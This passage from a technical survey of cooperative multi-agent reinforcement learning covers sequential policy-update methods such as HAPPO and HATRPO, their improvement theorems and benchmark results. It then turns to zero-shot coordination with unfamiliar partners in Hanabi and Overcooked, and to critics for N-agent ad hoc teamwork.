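This correction makes the old batch represent the updated teammates, so the team does not have to collect new data between updates. HAPPO replaces the advantage in PPO's clipped objective with $M_m$. HATRPO calculates the best direction for updating the policy, takes the largest step that keeps the average KL divergence within a limit $\delta$, and shortens the step if the sampled objective does not improve enough. After every agent has updated, both methods fit the value function to the returns in the batch.

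Suppose both agents in the payoff table choose B with probability 0.2, which gives an average payoff of 2.24. For each agent, B is worth $0.8\times3=2.4$ and A is worth $0.8\times2+0.2\times3=2.2$, so B looks better to both. Agent 1 updates first and raises its probability of B to 0.3. Before updating agent 2, the algorithm weights every sample in which agent 1 chose B by $0.3/0.2=1.5$ and every other sample by $0.7/0.8=0.875$. Agent 2's values become 2.1 for B and 2.3 for A, so it chooses B less often. If it lowers its probability of B to 0.1, the average payoff rises to 2.28. If both agents had raised their probabilities to 0.3 at once, the average would have stayed at 2.24.

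HATRPO and HAPPO coordinate the updates by passing action probabilities from each agent to the next. This requires centralised training but no critic beyond the value function that MAPPO already uses.

The correction can become noisy in large teams because it is a product of many ratios. HAPPO clips only the ratio of the agent being updated. With 17 agents whose ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the last agent's correction can range from about 0.03 to 18.

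### The improvement theorem

For the idealised algorithm, Kuba and colleagues prove that the return never falls from one round to the next. The proof starts from a lower bound on the return of any new joint policy $\bar\pi$:

$$J(\bar\pi)\ge J(\pi)+\sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L_m-C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_m,\bar\pi_m)\Big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_m$ is the total discounted advantage of agent $m$'s new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it, in the states that the old joint policy visits. The penalty covers the error from using those old states and grows with the largest KL divergence in any state. An agent can make its bracket zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so the maximum of each bracket is at least zero. If every agent maximises its own bracket, the return therefore cannot fall.

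The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state, that the advantages are exact for every state and joint action, and that each agent maximises its bracket exactly. It also assumes that the agents have separate policies, each giving every action at least some small probability. If every update order has a fixed, non-zero probability, the joint policies also approach Nash equilibria, in which no agent can raise the return by changing only its own policy.

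The practical algorithms drop all three main assumptions. The agents act on observations or histories, GAE estimates the advantages from samples, and each agent takes a limited number of gradient steps. The algorithms also replace the penalty, HATRPO with a limit on the average divergence and HAPPO with clipping.

The penalty would permit only tiny updates. Kuba and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which makes $C$ 39,600 times the largest advantage. Their smallest KL limit was 0.0001. An update at this limit has a penalty of at least 3.96 times the largest advantage, but its $L_m$ is at most about 1.41 times the largest advantage. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for updates as large as those in the experiments.

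Zhong and colleagues later gave a different proof that does not need small steps, using a framework they call heterogeneous-agent mirror learning. In any state, an agent can keep its old policy and get an advantage of zero, so exact maximisation never gives a negative advantage. By the decomposition, the joint advantage is never negative in any state either, so the new joint policy cannot have a lower return than the old one. The proof covers the idealised forms of both HATRPO and HAPPO, but it requires policies that can change in one state without changing in another. Neural networks cannot do this because the same weights determine the policy in every state, so the step limits still matter in practice.

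### The cost of sharing one policy

Kuba and colleagues also object to the parameter sharing that MAPPO normally uses. In their example, an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and all of them see the same state. The team gets 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise gets nothing. Agents with separate policies can always get 1. If all the agents must use the same policy and it chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

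$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}\le\frac{2}{2^n}.$$

The best shared policy chooses at random, earning an average of 0.5 with two agents and about 0.002 with ten. Sharing also limits the reward in the payoff table above, where two agents with one policy can average at most 2.25 because they cannot reliably choose different actions.

Giving each agent an identifying index, as is usual, removes this restriction. Zhong and colleagues accept that the index helps, but argue that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other when they train the same weights. How much this matters depends on the task. On SMAC, where most units are alike, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did far worse without shared weights.

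### The benchmark results

In the first experiments, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate on the three SMAC maps that Kuba and colleagues chose. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where a separate agent controls each leg or joint of a simulated robot, HATRPO and HAPPO achieved higher rewards than MAPPO, IPPO and MADDPG in every task, and their lead grew with the number of agents.

Zhong and colleagues later ran ten of SMAC's harder maps and five SMACv2 maps, with at least three runs per method. Averaging their median win rates over the maps gives:

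| Average win rate (%) | HAPPO | HATRPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten SMAC maps | 84.2 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 83.9 |
| Five SMACv2 maps | 40.4 | 40.9 | 43.4 | 45.6 |

HAPPO did worse than MAPPO on ten of the fifteen maps, and HATRPO did better than MAPPO on seven, worse on six and the same on two, although Zhong and colleagues describe both methods as comparable to or better than the alternatives. However, MAPPO's agents shared weights and the other methods' agents did not. With six hydralisks against eight zealots, HAPPO won 76.2% of battles, whereas MAPPO without sharing won 11.4% in experiments by Yu and colleagues. These figures come from separate studies, but the size of the gap suggests that updating agents in turn makes up for much of the performance lost without weight sharing.

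HAPPO did better in football, where players have more distinct roles. These are the shares of attempts that ended in a goal, averaged over six runs:

| Scoring rate (%) | HAPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and shoot | 96.9 | 94.9 | 8.1 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 77.3 | 76.8 | 8.1 |
| Three attackers against one defender | 94.7 | 88.0 | 8.1 |
| Counterattack, easy | 92.0 | 87.8 | 16.0 |
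| Counterattack, hard | 88.1 | 77.4 | 3.2 |

The largest gap between HAPPO and MAPPO was nearly 11 points, though MAPPO's standard deviation in that task was also 11 points. The difference was clearest in a humanoid robot with 17 agents, each controlling a different part of the body. HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO did not learn at all.

Most of these comparisons change two things at once, because HAPPO updates its agents in turn and also gives each its own network. The tests on a pair of simulated robot hands remove the second difference, since neither method shared weights there. HAPPO earned more reward than MAPPO in all three tasks, with three runs each. Kuba and colleagues also forced HATRPO's agents to share weights in two walking tasks. HATRPO did worse than before but still beat MAPPO, so separate networks do not fully explain its advantage. Its explicit KL limit may also have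 contributed, because MAPPO has only clipping.

The order of updates also matters. When Zhong and colleagues kept the same order in every round, HAPPO with two agents did worse throughout training than when the order varied. With six agents, it learned faster at first but ended up with a lower return.

### The extra training time

Updating in turn takes longer because no agent can start before the previous one has finished. Zhong and colleagues timed one million steps of training on a single graphics card:

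| Task | HAPPO, updates | MAPPO, updates | HAPPO, total | MAPPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 8.6 s | 4.9 s | 203 s | 198 s |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 25.3 s | 12.3 s | 451 s | 441 s |
| Humanoid, 17 agents | 76.7 s | 71.3 s | 912 s | 988 s |

HAPPO's update time grows by a little over four seconds per agent. MAPPO's also grows, because its single network has to learn from every agent's data. Running the simulator takes up most of the total training time, so HAPPO took only 8.1% and 8.6% longer than MAPPO over ten million steps in two tasks.

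With a much faster simulator, updates would take a larger share of the total time. A team with separate networks could also spread simultaneous updates over several processors, which HAPPO cannot do. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) therefore still lists poor scaling as a weakness of sequential updates.

### Keeping simultaneous updates small

Agents may not need to take turns if their steps are small enough. In the payoff table, if each agent moves from always choosing A to choosing B with probability $p$, the average payoff becomes $2+2p-4p^2$. The gain from individual switches grows in proportion to $p$, but the loss from both switching at once grows in proportion to $p^2$, so the team is better off for any $p$ between 0 and 1/2.

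The safe range shrinks as the team grows. Suppose each of $n$ agents adds 1 by switching, but every pair of agents that both switch costs the team 4. With two agents, this is the same game. The average payoff is now $2+np-2n(n-1)p^2$, so the team improves only if

$$p<\frac{1}{2(n-1)}.$$

The limit is 12.5% for five agents and about 2% for 27.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, use this idea to explain why IPPO and MAPPO work. Both clip each agent's probability ratio separately, which leaves out the changes in teammates' policies, so the standard proof for PPO does not apply. Sun and colleagues limit the combined change across the team instead. Their theorem states that for any agent $k$,

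$$J(\bar\pi_k)-J(\pi_k)\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{n}U_j-\frac{2n\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right\}.$$

$U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s update, $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\alpha$ is the sum of the changes in all the agents' policies. Sun and colleagues conclude that simultaneous updates can guarantee improvement if the clipping range is narrow enough for the number of agents.

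The theorem does not support this conclusion. The gains can add up to at most $2\xi\alpha$, because an agent gains only by changing its policy. With two agents and a discount of 0.99, the penalty is $396\xi\alpha$. As the updates get smaller, both shrink at the same rate, so the right-hand side never becomes positive. The bound limits how much an update can hurt performance, but it cannot be used to prove that any update helps. The bound for HATRPO avoids this problem because its penalty uses KL divergence, which shrinks roughly with the square of the change in the policy.

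Sun and colleagues' experiments still support the practical advice. The best clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that tight clipping helped MAPPO. IPPO and MAPPO also performed about equally well on SMAC maps of varying size and difficulty. Sun and colleagues infer that how the critic is trained may matter less than keeping updates small.

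### Other uses of the order

A2PO, the method in *Order Matters* (2023), keeps the sequential updates but changes the advantage estimates. HAPPO's correction accounts for the earlier agents' new policies at the current step only, while $\hat A$ is still computed as if all agents follow the old policies afterwards. A2PO also corrects the later steps before each agent's update, and caps the ratios at 1 to limit noise. Its lower bound on improvement is tighter than HAPPO's if the remaining errors are small enough, and HAPPO's is tighter than MAPPO's. A tighter bound does not by itself mean better results, especially when the bounds allow only tiny steps.

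Zhong and colleagues extended sequential updating to a family of algorithms called HARL. One member, HADDPG, changes one detail of MADDPG. When an agent updates its policy, the critic receives the new actions of the agents that have already updated instead of their old ones. In the payoff table, agent 1 compares 3 for B with 2 for A and switches to B. Agent 2 then compares 0 for B with 3 for A and stays with A. The method needs no probability ratios, because the centralised critic can evaluate the new joint action directly, which a decentralised critic could not do. HATD3 adds several stabilising techniques from single-agent learning, including a second critic to curb overestimates. It beat MATD3, the corresponding version of MADDPG, in all five of the main MuJoCo tasks. Wang and colleagues used HATD3 in 2025 as one of two baselines for testing whether experience from solo tasks speeds up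 team learning.

The Multi-Agent Transformer, from 2022, chooses the agents' actions in order, with each choice taking the earlier ones as input. If agent 1 chooses B in the payoff table, agent 2 sees this and chooses A. The agents also need this information during execution, so execution is not decentralised in the standard version.

None of the sequential update methods guarantees a good equilibrium. Matsunaga and colleagues show this with a game that pays 5 if two agents both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if they choose differently. Both agents start by choosing A 60% of the time. If they split the rest evenly between B and C, each agent's expected payoff is −5 for A, −14 for B and −12 for C. Simultaneous and sequential updates both lead the agents to settle on A, for a payoff of 5. Taking turns does not help them leave A because neither agent can improve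 by switching alone.

Their alternative, agent-chained policy optimisation (ACPO), treats each joint decision as a series of smaller ones. Agent 2's policy takes agent 1's action probabilities as an input, so it can learn to answer C with C. Agent 1's critic learns from agent 2's critic, and therefore values C at 20 instead of −12. In small problems with exact values, Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best joint policy from any starting point. They report that it outperformed other strong methods in the robot warehouse, SMACv2 and Multi-Agent MuJoCo, and that its lead grew with the number of agents.

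ACPO needs no messages during execution if all the agents observe the same state and have access to each other's policies, because agent 2 can then compute agent 1's action probabilities. With partial observations, agent 2 does not have agent 1's observations and has to estimate those probabilities, and the proof no longer applies.

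## Hanabi and Overcooked: teams that fail with unfamiliar partners

Training maximises the return a team earns with its current members, and every value function estimates returns for that same team. If an unfamiliar partner replaces one agent, an action to which the critic gave a high value may be worthless.

Suppose a Hanabi player happens to hint "red" when the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner happens to play that card. The team scores, so both actions get a positive advantage and become more likely. After many games, hinting "red" is a good way to get this partner to play its newest card, and an accurate critic gives the hint a high value. "Blue" would have worked just as well. Such an arbitrary agreement is called a convention, and neither agent can gain by abandoning it alone. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al.,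 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that had learned to use "red" or "yellow" in this way.

Researchers measure how much a team depends on its conventions by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what agents achieve with their training partners, and the cross-play score is what they achieve with partners from a separate training run. Agents achieve zero-shot coordination when they cooperate well with unfamiliar partners, starting with their first game together.

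### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

Two agents that train together and start by choosing among the ten levers at random expect to earn 0.1 from each 1.0 lever and 0.09 from the 0.9 lever. Chance decides which of the nine 1.0 levers they settle on, and after that they always earn 1.0. Another pair may settle on a different lever, and an agent from the first pair then earns nothing when playing with an agent from the second. If every pair settles on one of the nine at random, agents from different pairs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever pays less, but it is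 the only one that two strangers can both identify from the rules.

The nine better levers are interchangeable, so relabelling them leaves the game unchanged. Such a relabelling is called a symmetry. Other-Play trains an agent with a partner whose labels a random symmetry $\phi$ has shuffled:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets a partner that pulls each of the nine equally often, so it earns 0.11 on average. Shuffling never moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9. In 30 runs, agents trained with Other-Play chose that lever and earned 0.9 with unfamiliar partners too. The learning algorithm stays the same, and only the labels that each agent sees and acts on change between episodes. The designer has to know the symmetries beforehand.

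### Hanabi scores with partners and strangers

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 relabellings. Hu, Lerer and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, then the strongest learning method for the game, and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict which cards are playable. They trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and had each pairing play 10,000 games, scored out of 25:

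| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods are practically indistinguishable in self-play. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play prevents conventions that treat the colours differently, but it still allows equally arbitrary ones. One of the agents learned a convention in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card".

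Hu, Lerer and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

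*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) removes conventions without needing a list of symmetries. In its two-player toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Otherwise, Bob either guesses the animal, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and scores 1. Agents trained together use the light as a code for the animal and score 10, but two agents that learned opposite codes score −10 when paired.

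With off-belief learning, an agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them, but assumes that future play will follow the policy it is learning. The first base policy is random. Bob therefore treats the light as uninformative, so guessing has an expected value of 0 and he declines for 1 point. Alice can then get 1 by using the light, 1 by ending the game or $10-3=7$ by showing the animal, so she shows it. This works with any partner trained in the same way. The resulting policy becomes the base policy for a second level of training, where hints can take on meanings that follow from sensible play at the first level.

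In three-player Hanabi, the score of Other-Play agents fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play, where every player came from a different training run. The score of a fourth-level off-belief agent fell only from 23.38 to 23.02. But training one level after another takes a lot of computation, and the agents need a model of what the hidden cards would be under the base policy.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler hierarchy, in which each level learns the best response to the level below. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had trained the levels one at a time and never scored above 7 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once and report competitive results, including when paired with an agent that imitates people.

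### People as partners in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a research version of the video game Overcooked to study cooperation with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Both see the whole kitchen. The five kitchens have different bottlenecks, such as a narrow ring where the cooks block each other unless they move in the same direction.

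The researchers recorded about sixteen games between people in each kitchen and trained networks to imitate them. One imitator served as a training partner for a PPO agent, and another, trained on separate games, stood in for people in tests. Agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in, while the agent trained with an imitator did much better with it. The pattern was weaker when 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and was about level with the best alternative in the other two.

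Self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In the ring, they kept moving in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller with people than with the stand-in.

Fictitious Co-Play uses no human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each at the start, middle and end of training. They froze these 96 partners and trained one new agent to do well with all of them. The new agent has to adapt because its partners no longer learn. In a study with 114 people, it delivered more soups than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitator of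 human play. People also preferred it to all three.

Most of the benefit came from the weaker training partners. With an imitator as the test partner, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries, but only 4.7 when all its training partners were fully trained, even though they had 32 different sets of conventions.

A varied training population can still lack partners who behave like the people an agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook only tomato soup, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent that adds onions and makes the soup worthless. The agent's training partners had all pursued the game's reward, so none had such a preference. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) builds its population from deliberately different conventions. In tests with 25 people, its agent was the only one to score significantly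 higher than an expert human partner in the ring kitchen.

### Conventions or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another explanation for their results. Partners with unusual habits can lead an agent into situations it never met in training, and it may fail there even if success doesn't depend on a shared convention. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this by training ten PPO agents in the usual way and ten that started each episode from varied situations taken from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with itself.

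| Kitchen | Usual training, self-play | Usual training, cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, agents cooperated well with unfamiliar partners even after the usual training. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar situations, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8, but weaker in the ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. The ten agents also drew their starting situations from a common pool, which may have led them to learn the same habits. If most situations in the pool show cooks moving clockwise, for example, every agent is more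 likely to learn to move clockwise.

OvercookedV2 makes conventions matter by hiding information. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and only one can see the display that shows which recipe to cook. Some kitchens have a button that shows the recipe to both cooks, but pressing it lowers their reward. In others, cooks have to learn what a partner's signals mean from whether deliveries succeed, or infer the recipe from the ingredients the partner uses.

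In the simpler button kitchen, self-play agents signalled by placing ingredients on a counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with unfamiliar partners (cross-play), because wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starts raised the cross-play score to −17, Other-Play to 4 and Fictitious Co-Play to 46, although Fictitious Co-Play agents scored only 64 in self-play. Varied starts helped most in a kitchen where the ingredients reveal the recipe, raising cross-play from 36 to 112. These 2025 results are for policies trained on the game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has since tested coding agents, language models that write and run programs, in the same six kitchens.

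### Many kitchens, one partner

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent on many kitchens, so that it would have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, starting with a grid where two agents are rewarded for standing on different goal squares. On a fixed grid, self-play produces a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. Jha and colleagues moved the agents and the two goals at random in every episode but still trained each agent only with itself. The agents never trained on the original grid, but they reached 93.1% of the maximum there with unfamiliar partners. A perfectly adaptive agent would reach 95.5%.

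They then generated new Overcooked kitchens throughout training. The resulting agents cooperated better with strangers than agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play, even in the five standard kitchens, where only the other agents had trained. In 100 more new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero.

Eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agent trained on many kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict its actions. People still rated the many-kitchens agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than the E3T agent, and collided with it less. Jha and colleagues suggest that it follows people's plans even when they are poor, which lowers the score.

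### Conventions that people already have

Cross-play rewards agents for avoiding arbitrary conventions, but experienced Hanabi players use many, and a good partner has to understand them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built test partners from 147,621 games on a Hanabi website. The partners first learned to imitate the players, then improved through independent PPO with a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy. To prevent entrants from training with these partners, the researchers released only 3,079 of the games and keep the partners on their own server, where each entrant plays 1,000 games with them.

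The baselines included off-belief learning, Fictitious Co-Play and the language model DeepSeek-R1. Dizdarević and colleagues concluded that these methods had significant difficulty cooperating in ways compatible with human play. The website's players all follow variations of one published set of strategies, so the test measures how well an agent plays with committed players rather than beginners.

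Agents trained on enough human data can play very well with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained on human games outscored experts with more than 500 hours of play when both the agents and the experts were paired with a varied group of people. The experts scored clearly higher than the agents when their partners were also experts.

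### How much the shared value function is to blame

Both cooks see the whole kitchen in the original Overcooked game, so a critic that receives the global state has no more information than a local one. Extra information in the critic therefore did not cause the Overcooked failures. In the lever game, exact centralised and decentralised critics give the same average gradient, which pushes the agent towards whichever lever its partner is already more likely to choose.

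Gessler and colleagues show that training with one fixed partner is enough to make agents fail with unfamiliar ones. In their button game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one with an odd number and one with an even number. The animal determines which bulb lights up, so Bob can always identify the animal by whether the lit number is odd or even. Ten pairs were trained by independent Q-learning, which has no shared value function. Every pair succeeded, but the agents failed with unfamiliar partners because each Bob had seen only the bulbs for the buttons his own Alice preferred. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

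Conventions also form without a shared value function. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained Hanabi agents by IPPO with local critics, and varied only the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, the weight of PPO's bonus for random choices. They used four runs per setting, or five with five players:

| Players | Low $\alpha$, self-play | Low $\alpha$, cross-play | High $\alpha$, self-play | High $\alpha$, cross-play |
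|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low setting is 0.01, and the high setting is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. With the low setting, unfamiliar partners scored almost nothing in the larger games, although no critic received a teammate's information. With the same kind of critic, the high setting nearly closed the gap.

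Forkel and colleagues explain the effect with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. They get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. If an agent's partner shifts a small probability $\delta$ from the second action to the first, the first becomes better than the second by $8\delta$. The agent then also favours the first action, and this preference can grow into a convention. The entropy bonus pushes the probabilities of the first two actions back towards equality, and it is strong enough to prevent a convention if its weight $\alpha$ is above about 1.1. The third action is then the most probable, with a probability of 45% at the threshold. After training, the designer makes the agents always choose their most probable action, so they earn 1 with any partner.

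For policies with a separate parameter for every history and action, Forkel and colleagues prove that exact gradients always lead to the same joint policy once $\alpha$ is high enough, but that policy may be poor. If showing the animal in the cat-and-dog game loses 8 points instead of 3, Alice could still earn 2 by showing it. But with a high $\alpha$, Bob guesses too randomly for this to be worthwhile, so she ends the game for 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when $\alpha$ was too high for the agents to learn anything useful. Random actions also expose partners to more situations, so the Hanabi results do not separate the two explanations that Gessler and colleagues distinguish.

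Forkel and colleagues' agents shared their weights, but agents can also form conventions without doing so. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, each with its own network and stored experience. The two populations developed very different conventions for colour hints. Cross-play between them still averaged about 20 points, but only because the agents seldom gave colour hints. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether pairing agents that differ only in their random seed is a sufficient test.

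Errors in a value function can still help start a convention. If a critic happens to overrate red hints, the actor gives more of them and the partner learns to respond. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, Forkel and colleagues lowered GAE's $\lambda$, which makes the advantage estimates rely more on the critic. Cross-play averaged 24.48 at $\lambda=0.9$, 16.18 at 0.8 and 7.94 at 0.5, while self-play stayed above 24.4. The trend is not consistent, since cross-play was back at 20.09 at $\lambda=0$, and the averages at 0.8 and 0.5 are imprecise, with standard errors over 7 points.

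All of these critics were local. A centralised critic could make different errors and therefore lead to more or fewer conventions, but none of these studies compares local and centralised critics in cross-play. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO and IPPO in Hanabi, changing only the critic's input, but they measured self-play. A cross-play comparison would need many runs, because identical settings can give very different results. Forkel and colleagues trained two-player IPPO agents with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.9$ twice, with four runs each time, and the cross-play score averaged 15.45 in one set and 22.78 in the other.

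## N-agent ad hoc teamwork: critics that see unfamiliar teammates

The Hanabi and Overcooked studies do not establish how a centralised critic affects cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Researchers have partly answered this question using mixed teams, where the learning algorithm trains only some of the agents, by comparing critics that receive different amounts of information about the other agents.

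### Teams whose membership changes

Most research on ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with teammates whose behaviour was not set or agreed in advance, trains a single agent. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to several trained agents. In its example, three robots are needed to lift a box in a warehouse. Company A trains its robots together, but one or two of the three may belong to company B.

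A team has $M$ agents. At the start of each episode, a sampling procedure $X$ draws a number $N$ of controlled agents, whose policies the algorithm trains, and fills the other $M-N$ places with uncontrolled teammates. The goal is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{team}\sim X(U,C(\theta))}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $C(\theta)$ is the set of controlled policies with weights $\theta$, and $U$ is the set of uncontrolled ones. If $N$ is always 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork, and if $N=M$, it is the usual cooperative problem.

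Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why training a single agent to work with strangers, then copying it as often as needed, can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. A single controlled agent then wins 4/9 of the games whatever it does, so training does not favour either action. Two copies that each choose 1 with probability $p$ win with probability $(1-p)(1/3+p)$, which is at most 4/9 and falls to 0 if $p$ is 1. Two agents that train together can split the roles, with one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1. They win whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

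Wang and colleagues trained the uncontrolled teammates with five algorithms: VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning, IPPO and MAPPO. Even teams trained with the same algorithm had learned incompatible conventions. The controlled agents trained alongside one team from each algorithm, and the held-out test teams came from the same algorithms with new random seeds.

### POAM and its successors

POAM, short for policy optimization with agent modelling, adds a model of the teammates to IPPO. A recurrent encoder turns an agent's own history into a short vector, and a decoder uses that vector to predict every teammate's current observation and action. The prediction errors train both networks. The policy and the critic take the vector as an extra input, so the agent can respond differently to different kinds of teammates. After training, the agent still uses the encoder but no longer needs the decoder.

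POAM's critic is decentralised, but POAM still uses the uncontrolled teammates' data in training. The decoder learns to predict these teammates' observations and actions, and the critic also trains on their experience. The actor learns only from the controlled agents' data, because PPO's policy update is sensitive to actions that a different policy chose.

Wang and colleagues ran five trials on each of five tasks, a predator-and-prey task and four SMAC battles. POAM reached higher final returns than every baseline on three of the tasks. On the other two, the battles of 8 marines against 9 and 10 against 11, IPPO trained in the same mixed teams eventually caught up. Both methods did worse with held-out teammates than with familiar ones, but POAM kept a significant lead on the same three tasks. The benefit of modelling teammates may depend on the task. *JaxAHT* (2026), a large benchmark of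 ad hoc teamwork methods, found that modelling teammates helped mainly where agents have distinct roles, and that no algorithm was consistently best.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, built a centralised version of POAM whose critic receives the observations of all the controlled agents. In a battle of three stalkers against five zealots, this version improved on the original POAM by about 10% within the training budget.

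They also adapted the Multi-Agent Transformer to mixed teams, as MAT-NAHT. Its encoder takes the recent observations and actions of all the controlled agents, with those of uncontrolled teammates masked out, and predicts the team's value. MAT-NAHT converged in less than half as many steps as centralised POAM and achieved higher returns with all five types of held-out teammate. However, as in the original transformer, its agents share information during execution as well as training, so its better results cannot be attributed to the critic alone.

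Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the team's value differently. One part comes from cooperation among the controlled agents, and the other involves at least one uncontrolled teammate. Each agent $i$ has its own value $V_i$, which it learns from an adjusted reward:

$$\phi_i(R)=R-\sum_{j\ne i}\big(V_j(s)-\gamma V_j(s')\big).$$

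With one-step targets, every agent's prediction error is then $R+\gamma\sum_j V_j(s')-\sum_j V_j(s)$, so the individual values are trained to add up to the team's value, much as in VDN. The full method mixes targets that span different numbers of steps. Its justification uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's payoff, and pairs each coalition in a growing series with a return over a certain number of steps. This pairing is partly a choice, because all these returns have the same expected value. Wang and colleagues report that the method made IPPO and POAM learn faster and cooperate better with unseen teammates.

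### Adding the uncontrolled teammates' histories

In all these methods, the critic's input leaves out what the uncontrolled teammates see and do. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) ask whether the critic should receive that information during training. A controlled-history critic estimates $V(h^c)$ from the controlled agents' histories, $h^c$. A joint-history critic estimates $V(h^c,h^u)$, which also takes in the uncontrolled agents' histories, $h^u$. The policy never receives $h^u$.

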